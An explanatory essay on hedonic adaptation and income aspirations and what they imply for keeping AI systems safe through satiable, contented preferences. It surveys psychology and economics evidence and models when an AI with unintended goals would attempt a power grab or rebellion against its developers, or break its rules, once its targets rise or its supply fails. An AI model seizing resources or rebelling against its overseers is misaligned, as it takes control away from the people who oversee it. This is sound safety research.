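# Hedonic adaptation, returning desires and the reliability of contented AI

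## What a contented AI is supposed to offer, and three ways contentment can end

Hedonic adaptation, which psychologists also call the hedonic treadmill, is the fading of a felt gain or loss as the new situation becomes normal. It is used to explain why good fortune can leave people not much happier than before; lottery winners are the famous example. The strict version of the theory held that everyone drifts back to a neutral mood. Later evidence forced corrections, which the review *Beyond the hedonic treadmill* (2006) sets out. The set point, the level to which a person's happiness tends to return, need not be neutral, differs between people and can change.

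Some proposals for safe AI rely on contentment, a state in which an agent is satisfied with what it has and does not seek more. Human contentment often fails to last, and if an AI system's contentment wore off in the same way, the protection it provided would be lost too. Contentment can end in three ways, and how worried to be depends on which one occurs. A pleasure can fade, the standard for being satisfied can rise, or a satisfied desire can return, as hunger does after dinner.

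### Why a satisfied agent has little to gain

Money, computing power and control over events help with almost any goal, so an AI system with goals its developers never intended could have a reason to seize these resources. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) illustrates the problem with a system that wants paperclips. If the system values resources in strict proportion to their amount and thinks it has an even chance of taking over the universe, its developers would have to promise it more than half the universe to make cooperation the better option.

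Now suppose the system's preference is satiable, meaning that a limited amount of something meets it fully and more adds nothing. Let x be what the agent holds and k what it needs, and let its utility (the number that ranks outcomes for it) be

u = min(x/k, 1).

Utility u rises in proportion to holdings x until x reaches k, then stays at 1. If k = 10, an agent with x = 10 has u = 1, and would still have u = 1 with x = 1,000. Suppose a bid for power would leave this agent with 1,000 if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. With a chance of success p, the bid's expected utility is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. Doing nothing gives a utility of 1, so the agent rejects the bid whenever p is less than 1. An agent whose utility was simply x would compare 1,000p with 10, and would make the bid whenever p was greater than 1 in 100.

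Staying put also carries risk. If the agent puts only a probability q on keeping its 10, it compares p with q and stays put as long as the arrangement looks more reliable than the rebellion. Forethought reaches the same condition with a softer curve, u = 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is wealth in dollars, which keeps rising but never exceeds 1. Suppose the system gives rebellion a 50% chance of success and its developers a 51% chance of paying. The payment then has to satisfy 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01w)) > 0.5, which comes to about $394, or some ten cents a day. Because utility is capped at 1, that figure would hardly change whether the prize for a successful rebellion were a million dollars or a galaxy. Redwood Research's 2026 proposal, *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, uses similar reasoning to recommend that developers grant AI systems whatever they want that costs little.

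Forethought acknowledges that the argument may fail for a system powerful enough to be nearly sure of winning. Such a system has a p close to 1, and it may see no promise of payment as more reliable than that. *Can the AI be satisfied*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, raises a different objection. It observes that people fight for air when their diving gear fails but do not hoard oxygen, yet would take vastly more wealth if it were easy to get. A set of preferences is insatiable as a whole if even one of them is insatiable.

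If the agent also has a slight taste for more resources, its utility might be u = min(x/10, 1) + 0.001x. Sitting still is then worth 1.01, a successful bid for 1,000 is worth 2, and the agent gambles whenever the chance of success is above 50.5%. For a prize of a million, a chance of about one in a thousand is enough. But this result depends on the extra taste being unbounded. If it could never add more than 0.02, a successful bid would be worth at most 1.02, and the agent would need about a 99% chance of success to gamble. So the objection applies to mixtures that contain even a weak unbounded want, and much less to mixtures in which every want is bounded. If Anyone Builds It also raises a problem that the formula leaves out, which is that an agent that is never certain it has its 10, or that wants to guard its 10 for ever, can always find a use for more.

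Current AI systems do not seem to be contented by default. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered language models hypothetical choices between a coin-flip and a sure sum. Newer models mostly chose the option with the higher expected payoff. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, increasingly so with larger sums, but it still preferred a coin-flip between $5 million and $15 million to any sure sum below around $8.5 million. An agent whose needs were met by a modest sum would have no reason to turn down a smaller sure sum. Caution alone would not show contentment. As Mikaelson and colleagues point out, a person may take the sure sum because she dislikes risk or because she has no use for more money, and their gambles do not distinguish these reasons.

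### Three changes over time

The argument does not require AI systems to be conscious, although words like "satisfied" suggest an inner life. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) treats a preference as part of a convenient explanation of what a goal-directed system does. In that sense, a machine could have a preference that at least fourteen stars exist. Similarly, a machine's "feeling" can mean an internal signal that rises and falls roughly as a feeling does in people.

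Start again from x = k = 10 and let time pass. The table follows the numbers for each kind of change.

| | Start | 1 period on | 2 periods on | 3 periods on | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fading feeling: satisfaction | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Rising target: k | 10 | 11 | 11.5 | 11.75 | 12 |
| Rising target: u | 1 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Returning need: u without new supply | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
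| Returning need: u with 10 supplied each period | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

**The feeling fades.** Let satisfaction be x minus a baseline, and let the baseline start at 0 and close half the gap to x each period. Satisfaction runs 10, 5, 2.5 and so on down to nothing, while the agent's holdings stay exactly where they were. Its choices may not change at all. The baseline is the same today whichever option the agent picks, so subtracting it leaves the options in the same order. (Shulman and Bostrom give the general rule: adding a constant to a utility function does not affect choices.)

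Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and reward, contains a quantity that behaves just like this. A reward is a number that scores an outcome. A value estimate is the program's current prediction of the reward to come. The prediction error is the difference between the reward it receives and the reward it expected, and after each trial the program shifts its estimate by some fraction of the error, the learning rate. Dayan (2022), in *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, gives the full equations, in which the error also includes any change in predicted future reward. For a single step they reduce to

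error = r − V, and then V becomes V + α × error,

where r is the reward, V the estimate and α the learning rate. With r = 10, V starting at 0 and α = ½, the errors are 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25, the same series as the fading satisfaction. Meanwhile V climbs to 10 and stays there. Offer the program an alternative that pays 4 and it will still pick the 10, although neither payment is news any longer.

The exception is an agent built to pursue satisfaction itself, the quantity that fades. Because its baseline keeps rising, it would need 5 more units every period, indefinitely, to hold satisfaction at 10 in this example.

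**The target rises.** In this case k, the agent's aspiration level, changes over time, which is called aspiration adaptation. The aspiration level is the amount the agent treats as good enough. Suppose k moves halfway each period towards 1.2 times current holdings. If holdings stay at 10, k rises to 11 and then approaches 12, so u falls to 0.91 and then towards 0.83, although the agent has lost nothing. Extra resources are worth something again, and the bid for power now beats sitting still once its chance of success passes 83%.

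The threshold is one divided by the multiplier, and the choice of 1.2 was arbitrary. An agent whose target settled at five times its holdings would end up at u = 0.2 and take any gamble with more than a 20% chance of success. With a multiplier of exactly 1, the target would only catch up with holdings, and the agent would suffer only if its holdings later fell. Developers could not solve the problem with one large payment. If they gave the original agent 1,000, its target would rise to 605, then 902.5, then past 1,000 in the third period. To keep u at 1, its holdings would have to grow by 10% a period. At that rate, the agent would need the hundredfold fortune that added nothing at the start within 49 periods.

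A person whose life improves may report no more satisfaction because their standards have risen or because the good feeling has faded, and it can be hard to tell which. Kahneman (2008), in *The sad tale of the aspiration treadmill*, describes an attempt to separate these explanations. He suspected that people in pleasant circumstances were happier but judged their lives by a higher standard. If so, income or marriage should affect how people feel from hour to hour more than how satisfied they say they are. His team had large samples of women reconstruct a day episode by episode and found the reverse, so he gave up the idea. This result counts against the claim that high standards conceal happiness. The safety argument depends on a separate question, whether people's targets rise with what they get and whether they then work for more.

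**The need returns.** In the last case, k stays at 10, but the agent uses up its holdings every period, as a body uses up a meal. This is a regenerating desire, which returns without growing. The agent uses 1,000 units over a hundred periods but never needs more than 10 at a time, so a steady supply keeps u at 1 indefinitely.

If the supply stops, the agent becomes dangerous, because u falls to 0, it has nothing left to lose, and any bid with any chance of success is an improvement. Doubt about the supply can also cause trouble, at least where the agent can store things, because 1,000 units in hand would cover a hundred periods. The surplus that was useless to a permanently satisfied agent is now a reserve. People don't stockpile oxygen partly because they don't expect the air to run out. Keeping an agent like this safe requires a reliable supply, and a larger supply is not a substitute for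 a reliable one.

### Liking and wanting

The distinction neuroscientists draw between liking and wanting helps to sort these cases. Liking is how good an outcome is when it arrives, and wanting is how strongly the agent works to get it. People usually assume that the two rise and fall together, and neuroscientists long assumed that the brain chemical dopamine produced both.

The first evidence that liking and wanting can occur separately came from rats. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews experiments in which researchers destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of the animals' brains. The rats never again ate, drank or pursued any reward of their own accord, but they still liked sweetness. When the researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths, they made the same facial movements of enjoyment as any other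 rat.

According to Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction, by contrast, repeated drug use can make vulnerable people's dopamine systems more reactive to anything associated with the drug, so that wanting grows while liking stays level or declines. People can even want a drug without noticing it. In one study, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said that both were worthless and that they were sampling them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

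AI systems have no dopamine, and "wanting" in this research means a pull triggered by cues, which is narrower than ordinary desire. But liking and wanting can still change separately in an AI system. A fading feeling therefore looks fairly harmless, because it is a loss of liking, and the agent may go on choosing exactly as before. A rising target is a change in wanting, and it gives the agent a use for resources it would once have passed up. A returning need switches wanting on and off. In this case liking and wanting rise together, since hunger also makes food more enjoyable, according to the review *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*. Signs of satisfaction, such as a system's cheerful reports about its situation, are weak evidence of safety because they bear on liking, and wanting can grow without it, as it does in addiction.

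Effort is also an imperfect guide to how much an agent wants more. Forethought stresses that a utility function describes an agent's choices between gambles, not how hard it will work. A system could work as hard for its thousandth dollar as for its tenth and still refuse to risk what it has for a million. For safety, what matters is what an agent would risk, or which rules it would break, to get more.

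### Where a change could take hold

Adaptation is not inevitable in a machine. Boredom and tolerance reduce the pleasure that people get from repeated experiences, and Shulman and Bostrom expect that designers could loosen such limits in digital minds. A target can also rise with past gains only if the system keeps some record of them. A language model could keep that record in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns input into output, or in its context, the text available to it in the current session. Some products add a memory, which stores notes from earlier sessions and puts them back into the context. A model with fixed weights and no memory starts every session with the same k, however well the last one went. Memory could carry a raised target into later sessions, and continual learning, which updates the weights while the model is in use,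 could store the raised target in the weights.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wrote a description of a character for whom extra resources quickly lose their value. They either placed it in the context of four language models or trained the models' weights so that they behaved as though it were there. All four readily followed the written description. Training worked well on the two models from Google's Gemma family and much less well on the two from Alibaba's Qwen family, although the best Qwen versions held up better than rival training methods when the researchers changed the format of the test. In all four models, the training also unintentionally strengthened a preference for immediate reward. The trained character lasts until further training alters it, while the one in the context disappears as soon as someone leaves the description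 out.

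## Lottery winners and people followed through major life events

The psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell introduced the hedonic treadmill in 1971, drawing on research on perception. A medium-sized box feels heavy to someone who has spent the morning lifting light boxes, but light to someone who has been moving pianos. The psychologist Harry Helson had explained such effects by proposing that people judge each new stimulus against an adaptation level, an average of past stimuli that shifts with each new one. Brickman and Campbell applied the same rule to pleasure. On their account, a pay rise feels good only until the adaptation level catches up.

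Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, describe some odd conclusions that followed. Only a constant stream of new and better things could keep anyone happy, and no government could make its population happier for long. Low standards would be an advantage, so Brickman and Campbell concluded that "the happiest adult is one who had a moderately unhappy childhood". They also thought people compare their lives with other people's, so a pay rise can disappoint if colleagues got a bigger one.

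In 1999 Shane Frederick and George Loewenstein put the theory into two equations. Let X be a person's circumstances, L the adaptation level, a the speed of adaptation (between 0 and 1) and s the satisfaction the person feels. Then

next L = a × X + (1 − a) × current L

s = c + f(X − L),

where f turns the gap between circumstances and adaptation level into a feeling. If f leaves the gap as it is, a is ½ and c is 0, a lasting jump in circumstances from 0 to 10 produces the fading satisfaction of the previous section (10, 5, 2.5 and so on). The new element is c, which stands for whatever remains good or bad about a circumstance however long it lasts. With c = 3, the series runs 13, 8, 5.5 and levels off at 3. On the strict treadmill theory c is 0 for everything, and much of the later research amounts to a search for events where it isn't.

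Frederick and Loewenstein allowed for a second process, in which people become less sensitive to differences of any kind and f flattens. While good fortune lasts, this looks just like a rising adaptation level, but the two differ once the good fortune ends. If a person's adaptation level has risen to 10 and their circumstances drop back to 0, they feel −10 (leaving c aside), which is worse than if they had never been lucky. Someone who has only become less sensitive barely notices the loss.

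### Two studies of lottery winners

In the best-known test, from 1978, Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman interviewed 22 people who had won large prizes in the Illinois state lottery, 29 people who had been paralysed in accidents, and 22 controls who had experienced neither. Each rated their present happiness from 0 to 5. The winners averaged 4.00, the controls 3.82 and the accident victims 2.96. The winners also took less pleasure than the controls in ordinary things like eating breakfast or talking with a friend (3.33 against 3.82), as the theory would predict if a great thrill makes small pleasures seem smaller.

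The study's figures do not support the conclusion it became famous for, that neither a fortune nor a catastrophe makes much difference to happiness in the end. This is most evident for the accident victims, who were clearly less happy than the controls. *Beyond the hedonic treadmill*, by Ed Diener, Richard Lucas and Christie Scollon, puts the gap at about 0.75 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), which would place the average accident victim below about three-quarters of the controls. Brickman's team emphasised that the victims scored above the midpoint of the scale, higher than one might have expected. But a surprisingly high score mainly shows that outsiders are bad at guessing how paralysed people feel. To show adaptation, researchers have to compare injured people with uninjured ones, and ideally with themselves before the injury.

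The study was too small to establish whether the winners differed from the controls. With 22 people in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.6 standard deviations before researchers can tell it from chance. The winners scored 0.18 points higher than the controls, roughly a sixth of a standard deviation. To reliably detect a true difference that small, the team would have needed around 600 people in each group.

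The researchers also had no record of how happy these people had been beforehand. They asked them to rate their past happiness, and the accident victims remembered theirs as far higher than the controls did (4.41 against 3.32). Brickman and his colleagues attributed this to nostalgia, which makes such memories a poor substitute for ratings made at the time.

A lottery can support a much better study because it hands out fortunes at random, which researchers could not afford to do. But the study has to compare people who had the same chance of winning, since those who buy more tickets win more often and may differ in other ways. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini solved this problem in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020), which used the records of Swedish lotteries. Östling, Cesarini and Lindqvist explain the method in *Association Between Lottery Prize Size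 and Self-reported Health Habits* (2020), which applied it to the same group of players.

In Kombi, a lottery that people subscribe to by the month, they matched each large-prize winner with four non-winners of the same age and sex who had bought the same number of tickets that month. In Triss, a scratch-card lottery, some players won a place on a television show, where they drew a further prize from a fixed set. Everyone who qualified in the same way under the same prize plan had the same chance of each prize, so the team could compare people who drew large prizes with people who drew small ones. For each outcome they then estimated

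Y = α × P + (earlier characteristics) + (comparison group) + error,

where Y is a person's answer in standard deviations and P is the prize in units of $100,000. The group term makes the estimate of α, the effect of the money, rest entirely on comparisons between people who had equal chances.

Sweden's statistics agency carried out the survey in autumn 2016, 5 to 22 years after the draws. The covering letter did not mention lotteries. Of the 4,820 people the agency approached, 3,344 replied, and the researchers found no sign that the size of a person's prize affected whether they replied. A little over 400 had won at least 1.5 million kronor (roughly $230,000), according to Stockholm University's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*.

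The large-prize winners were more satisfied with their lives than people who had won little or nothing, even more than ten years after the win. They also said they were slightly happier, but that difference could have been chance. The clearest effect was on how satisfied people were with their finances, which Östling and colleagues put at 0.067 standard deviations per $100,000. If the effect is proportional, a $500,000 prize would be worth about a third of a standard deviation. How people felt about their health, friends and family did not change. Most winners still had a good part of the money after a decade, so the survey mostly measured how people feel about winnings they have kept.

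Erik Lindqvist suspects that people answer a question about happiness by considering how they feel at the moment, and a question about satisfaction by considering whether they have what they can reasonably ask of life. If he is right, the money improved winners' judgement of their lives more than their mood. That would count against the view that winners' standards rise to match their winnings, because higher standards should have made them judge their lives less favourably. It would also agree with the result that led Kahneman to give up his idea of an aspiration treadmill.

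But the survey does not show that a burst of happiness came and went. Respondents reported how happy they were "all in all", which is a poor measure of momentary mood. Each person answered only once, at least five years after the draw, so the survey would have missed it if some winners had been overjoyed for a year.

### Marriage, widowhood, unemployment and disability

Most life events, unlike lottery wins, do not happen to people at random. Happy people are more likely to marry, for example, so comparing married and single people reveals little about how marriage affects happiness. Researchers therefore survey a very large number of people every year. Some of them will marry, lose a job or fall ill, and researchers can then compare their answers from before and after the event.

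The German Socio-Economic Panel has asked people about their life satisfaction every year since 1984. Richard Lucas, Andrew Clark, Yannis Georgellis and Ed Diener used 15 years of its data, covering more than 24,000 people, to study marriage and widowhood (2003) and unemployment (2004). Lucas then studied divorce using more years of the German data, and disability using both the German panel and a British one. The disability study followed 679 Germans and 272 Britons who became disabled during the surveys. The table gives the average pattern for each event, as *Beyond the hedonic treadmill* and Luhmann and Intelisano report.

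| Event | Average life satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Marriage | Rises around the wedding, then returns to its earlier level within a few years |
| Widowhood | Falls steeply, then recovers over about eight years, though not quite completely |
| Divorce | Falls, then recovers; reviews disagree about whether the recovery is complete |
| Unemployment | Falls and stays lower, even after people find new work |
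| Disability | Falls by a moderate to large amount and hardly recovers |

Disability is the clearest exception to the treadmill. The researchers had an average of about seven years of answers from before people became disabled and seven from after. People officially certified as 100% disabled reported life satisfaction 1.20 standard deviations below their own earlier level. Mood may recover more than life satisfaction does. A 1982 study found that people with spinal cord injuries had strong negative emotions one week after the accident, but two months later their strongest emotion was happiness. So a person may feel cheerful much of the time and still judge, year after year, that their life is worse than it was.

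The result for unemployment is stranger, because the harm outlasts the event. People who have found a new job report lower satisfaction than before they lost the first one. Frederick and Loewenstein's equations predict that they will feel better than before for a while, because a new job of the same kind restores the old X, while L has, if anything, dropped during the months without work. Diener and colleagues count the lasting drop in satisfaction among the results that no theory of adaptation had yet explained.

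Four sources agree that unemployment does lasting harm to well-being, but they disagree about divorce. In Luhmann and Intelisano's summary, people on average adapt to divorce within a few years. *Adaptation and the Set-Point Model of Subjective Well-Being*, a review of the large panel studies, lists it among the events with lasting effects, and *Repeated Bereavement Takes Its Toll on Subjective Well-Being* cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others) in which the decline also lasted. *A Summary of Current Findings on Quality of Life Domains* describes research in which marriage, divorce and widowhood had no long-term effect, but unemployment still did harm after five years. Satisfaction often starts to fall before the divorce itself, so some of the disagreement may be due to which year counts as "before".

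Marriage may bring a lasting gain in life satisfaction, even though it looks like the treadmill's best case because people return to their old level on average. Life satisfaction tends to drift down at the ages when people typically marry. Suppose a woman rates her life 7.0 before her wedding and 7.0 again five years later, while similar women who stayed single have slipped from 7.0 to 6.8. She is back at her baseline, but 0.2 points above where she would otherwise have been. In 2012, Stevie Yap, Ivana Anusic and Lucas compared married people with a matched unmarried group and found that the married people returned to their old level but stayed above the others. Most panel studies had no such group, so some of what researchers have called adaptation may be a lasting gain that offset a general decline.

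### A set point that can move

Diener, Lucas and Scollon used these findings to propose five revisions to the treadmill theory. The first is that most people return to a positive level of happiness. In about three-quarters of the samples Diener had reviewed, people reported more pleasant than unpleasant emotion, and 80% of respondents to the World Values Survey called themselves quite or very happy.

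The second revision is that the set point differs between people, partly because of their genes. David Lykken and Auke Tellegen, who gave the set point its name in 1996, estimated from twins that genes account for 80% of the variation in the stable part of people's happiness. They suggested that trying to be happier may be as futile as trying to be taller. Genes account for much less of the variation in wellbeing at a single moment or over a short period, and Luhmann and Intelisano give an average across studies of 30–40%. Even high heritability does not make a person's level of happiness permanent. Identical twins often differ in happiness, which suggests that genes set a range and that events can move a person up or down within it.

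Third, one person can have several set points. In a large Australian panel, older people reported less pleasant emotion than younger people, but also less unpleasant emotion and more satisfaction with their work. Unpleasant emotion was much more stable over time. The correlation between a person's levels eight years apart was 0.48 for unpleasant emotion and 0.23 for pleasant emotion, where 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 would mean none. If a fixed baseline describes any part of happiness well, it may be unpleasant emotion.

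The fourth revision, which did the most damage to the original theory, is that set points can change. Frank Fujita and Diener followed Germans for 17 years and compared each person's average life satisfaction over the first five years with their average over the last five. For 24% of them the average had changed significantly, and for 9% it had changed by around two standard deviations or more. Averaging over five years prevents a single bad year from being mistaken for a new baseline.

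People adapt to the same event in different ways. The average for marriage was flat, but some people were still more satisfied many years later, and others had become less satisfied and stayed so. These changes varied from person to person almost as much as initial satisfaction had. Lucas and his colleagues found that less satisfied people gained more from marrying, perhaps because happy people already had plenty of friends and support. They had expected the happiest people to gain most. So much variation is hard to explain if adaptation is an automatic process like the regulation of body temperature, which works in much the same way in everyone.

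Psychologists have offered several explanations for why the effects of some changes wear off and others last. Kahneman and Richard Thaler proposed that a circumstance keeps affecting people for as long as it draws their attention, and Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert added that people stop noticing what they have explained to themselves. People soon stop noticing a new kitchen, for example, but chronic pain keeps drawing their attention. Nobody had tested these ideas rigorously when Diener and his colleagues wrote.

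Another account, the Hedonic Adaptation Prevention Model, combines two of the changes set out in the previous section: the feeling fades and the standard rises. After a pay rise, each restaurant dinner brings a little less joy than the last, and the person comes to expect good restaurants and is disappointed by ordinary ones. According to the model, variety and appreciation slow both processes. A short study that followed people over time gave the model some early support.

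More recent studies differ on how common lasting change is, and their results depend heavily on definitions. *Change and stability* (Lysberg, Bertelsen and colleagues, 2020) followed 14,531 Norwegians for about 20 years from their twenties or thirties. Around 20% had stable life satisfaction, more than 70% fluctuated, and 6–9% changed by at least two standard deviations over the whole period. A 2018 German study that sorted people by a different method found that 61% were stable. The Norwegians answered only three times, about a decade apart, so the effect of a good or bad week could easily be mistaken for a real fluctuation. The figure for large long-term change is probably more trustworthy, and it is close to Fujita and Diener's 9%.

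*Resilience of self-reported life satisfaction* (Kubiszewski, Zakariyya and colleagues, 2020) used annual answers from 12,643 people in Australia, each of whom had taken part at least eight times, to measure how much each person's rating varied from year to year on a scale from 0 to 10. The typical standard deviation was 0.87 among people whose long-run average was 6.5 or more, 1.54 among those in the middle and 1.96 among those who averaged less than 4.5. Satisfied people's ratings were steadier partly because of the scale's upper limit, since someone who usually answers 9 has little room to go up. Satisfied people also mostly stayed satisfied, which may be good news about contentment. But a steady rating alone does not show that a person would return to it after a shock, as a set point requires.

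Two studies from 2024 covered whole countries. Greyling and Rossouw (2024), in *Reactions to macro-level shocks and re-examination of adaptation theory using Big Data*, scored the mood of tweets from ten countries around the first Covid lockdowns and the Russian invasion of Ukraine. Mood fell both times and returned to its earlier level within two to three weeks. This may be too fast to be adaptation in the sense of the panel studies, because people can stop tweeting about a lockdown long before they are used to it. Blanchflower and Bryson (2024), in *Were COVID and the Great Recession well-being reducing?*, note that British surveys recorded a large fall in life satisfaction in March 2020 and a slow recovery. In their own analysis of surveys from many countries, life satisfaction changed only modestly during both Covid and the Great Recession. British research on the 2008 financial crisis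 found little change in life satisfaction overall, but larger falls among people who had lost their jobs or income, or who were ill or disabled.

### Whether people went on to seek more

The studies show that people often adapt but seldom completely, and that how far they adapt depends on the event and the person. The argument about contented AI also involves another part of Brickman and Campbell's treadmill theory, which says that people pursue the next achievement because they wrongly expect it to make them happy, then do the same again when it doesn't. None of the studies in this section tested that part.

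The studies recorded how satisfied people said they were. Suppose a man rates his life 7 before a promotion, 8 just after it and 7 again three years later. He may have settled into the new job and want nothing more, or he may be working weekends to get the next promotion. His ratings would be the same in both cases. Lasting satisfaction wouldn't prove that he had stopped wanting more either, since a person can be both satisfied and ambitious.

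Dissatisfaction sometimes moves people to act. Blanchflower and Bryson cite research in which people who were unhappy with their jobs were more likely to quit, although anxiety and depression about work were poor predictors of quitting. But people who leave a bad job are trying to escape it, so their leaving is little evidence of whether people who have done well will want to do better still.

The best behavioural evidence here comes from the Swedish lottery players, and it weighs against the treadmill. Many large-prize winners cut their working hours, and they spent the money gradually over many years. In earlier research on the wider group of players, the reduction in work was modest but long-lasting. People whose targets had outgrown their winnings would have had reason to work as much as before, or more. These winners behaved more as though extra money had become less useful to them,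 though most had not lost interest in it. The survey's wellbeing questions did not cover how much money winners now felt they needed, which would have been the most direct measure of a raised target.

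## How income aspirations rise with income

Since the early 1970s, economists have asked people how much money they feel they need, though the Swedish survey did not ask lottery winners this. The amounts people name rise with their incomes, but by less than the incomes do. These answers roughly measure the aspiration level, an idea that entered economics through a theory of decision-making.

### Simon's good-enough rule

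The economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), argued that people cannot put a value and a probability on every outcome and then pick the best option, which is what standard theory expects of them. Instead, they look for an option that meets their aspiration level and stop when they find one. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, survey more than 60 years of work on this rule, which economists call satisficing. They conclude that it usually does worse than optimising when people know the odds, but can do very well when they don't.

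In Simon's example, a person selling a house regards $15,000 as acceptable. An outcome counts as 1 if it is satisfactory and 0 if it isn't, so $16,000 and $25,000 both count as 1. The seller would prefer $25,000, but offers may come one at a time, and he has to answer each before he sees the next. The rule also saves a lot of thinking. Simon estimated that 16 moves from the middle of a chess game could go about 10²⁴ ways, and found that a player looking for a good move rather than the best one could manage by examining fewer than 100.

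Simon suggested, as "a vague principle", that a person's aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. If it stayed fixed, a person might be stuck with a target that no option meets, or one that almost every option meets.

Raising the target can be rational. Simon showed that a seller who knows the odds should refuse any offer below the price she can expect to get by waiting. Suppose she gets one offer a day, equally likely to be $10,000 or $20,000, and must sell by a deadline. With one day left after today, waiting is worth $15,000 on average, so she should accept nothing lower. With two days left her minimum is $17,500, and with three it is $18,750. Her target is higher when she has more chances of a high offer, even though she hasn't become used to anything. An AI system could raise its target for the same reason after learning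 that more was available.

A person who can't find a satisfactory option can lower their target or widen their search to options they had ignored. Simon thought more persistent organisms would rely more on widening the search. In an AI system, this could be the more dangerous response, because the options it had ignored might include breaking its rules.

### Preference drift

In 1971 the Dutch economist Bernard van Praag published results from a Belgian survey that asked people to put their own figures on good and bad incomes. Van Praag (2004), in *The Connexion between Old and New Approaches to Financial Satisfaction*, repeats the exercise with German data from 1997. Respondents filled in the household income they would call very low, low, still insufficient, just sufficient, good and very good, given their own circumstances. For each person he averaged the logarithms of the six answers,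 which gives a single midpoint m, and then estimated

m = constant + α × log(household income) + β × log(family size).

If α were 0, rich and poor households of the same size would name the same amounts. If α were 1, the amounts would rise in proportion to income, and a higher income would bring no lasting gain in satisfaction. Among 3,962 West German workers α was 0.53, and van Praag's usual range is 0.5 to 0.6. He calls this effect of income on the amounts preference drift.

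Suppose a household earns 4,000 marks a month and regards 3,000 as enough, so it has 1.33 times what it needs. Its income then doubles to 8,000, which is 2.67 times what it needs by the old standard. As the household adjusts, its standard rises by a factor of 2^0.53, or 1.44, to about 4,330 marks, so it now has 1.85 times what it needs. It is better off than before, but only by as much as a 39% rise would have made it if its standard had stayed the same. It had reason to expect more, because people judge a possible pay rise by their current standard.

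With α below 1, a large enough rise in income can keep it permanently above the target. On the same figures, a household with 1,000 marks would say it needed about 1,440, and if its income then rose to 4,000, its target would settle at 3,000. No single payment could do this for the AI system in the earlier example, because its target always settled at 1.2 times its holdings. A developer would therefore want to know whether a system's target rises in full proportion to its holdings or by less.

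Drift was stronger for the more comfortable standards. The estimate of α rose from 0.47 for a "very low" income to 0.57 for a "very good" one, while family size mattered less the higher the standard. Van Praag interprets the effect of family size as reflecting real needs and the effect of one's own income as psychological.

All these figures compare different households at a single point in time. People with expensive tastes may have worked harder to earn more, in which case their high standards came before their high incomes.

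### Swiss incomes and Swiss neighbours

Stutzer (2003), in *The Role of Income Aspirations in Individual Happiness*, used interviews with Swiss residents from the early 1990s to study how high income aspirations affect life satisfaction and where those aspirations come from. Interviewers asked people what income they would consider sufficient and how satisfied they were with life on a scale from 1 to 10. Among the 4,554 people in his main analysis of aspirations, those with a 10% higher income named a sufficient income that was 4.2% higher on average, after controlling for factors such as age, education and family.

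Among people with the same aspirations, those with twice the income were about 0.30 points more satisfied with life. Among people with the same income, those with aspirations twice as high were 0.27 points less satisfied. But people with twice the income also tend to have aspirations about a third higher, which cancels 0.11 points of the gain, or a little over a third, and leaves 0.19. Stutzer could not rule out that satisfaction depends only on the ratio of income to aspirations.

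People who understate their income in an interview may also understate their needs, which would create a false link between the two. Stutzer therefore used a second Swiss survey to compare people's incomes in 1999 with the minimum they said they needed in 2000. A 10% higher income was associated with a 4.5% higher minimum. This makes misreporting in a single interview a less likely explanation, but it still compares richer people with poorer people.

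People whose finances had changed provide better evidence that people adjust to their own past. Among people with the same current income, those who had once been much better off gave a figure for sufficient income about 13% higher than those whose finances had stayed the same. Those who had once been much worse off gave a figure only about 4% lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Stutzer concludes that aspirations rise faster than they fall. Simon had thought this kind of asymmetry likely. If an AI system's target behaved this way, a temporary increase in supply could leave the system less contented than if the increase had never happened.

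Using tax records for 490 communities, Stutzer also found that the income people considered sufficient was 1.9% higher in communities where average income was 10% higher. Living costs can be higher in rich communities, so he compared residents who had contact with their neighbours with those who did not. The effect was 2.3% for those with contact and 1.2% for the rest, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The contrast was clearer when he used the proportion of rich taxpayers instead of average income. High prices should affect both groups alike, so some of the effect probably comes from people comparing themselves with their neighbours.

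The average household in the sample had 5,653 francs a month and called 4,422 sufficient. By their own account, then, most of these people probably had enough. Few of them would have turned down a pay rise, and a "sufficient" income is evidently not the point at which people stop wanting more. (Why people go on earning and saving beyond their needs is a separate subject.)

### How much of a rise in income lasts

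*Happiness Adaptation to Income and to Status in an Individual Panel* (Di Tella, Haisken-De New and MacCulloch, 2007; published in a journal in 2010) followed 7,812 West Germans in the German Socio-Economic Panel between 1984 and 2000. It related each person's life satisfaction to their household income in the current year and in each of the previous four years.

The coefficient on current income was 0.23, which means that doubling a person's income adds 0.16 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The coefficients on the four earlier years added up to −0.15, so about 65% of the gain had gone after four years. The remaining coefficient of 0.08, or about 0.06 points for a doubling of income, was too small to distinguish from zero.

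The exact percentage varies with the method and the group studied. When Di Tella and his colleagues used three earlier years, which let them include more people, the effect fell from 0.25 to 0.14, a loss of 44%. Women, employees and supporters of left-wing parties adapted to income, whereas the self-employed and supporters of right-wing parties showed lasting gains. The Swedish lottery winners, whose gains were random, were also still more satisfied after a decade. Partial adaptation fits these results better than complete adaptation.

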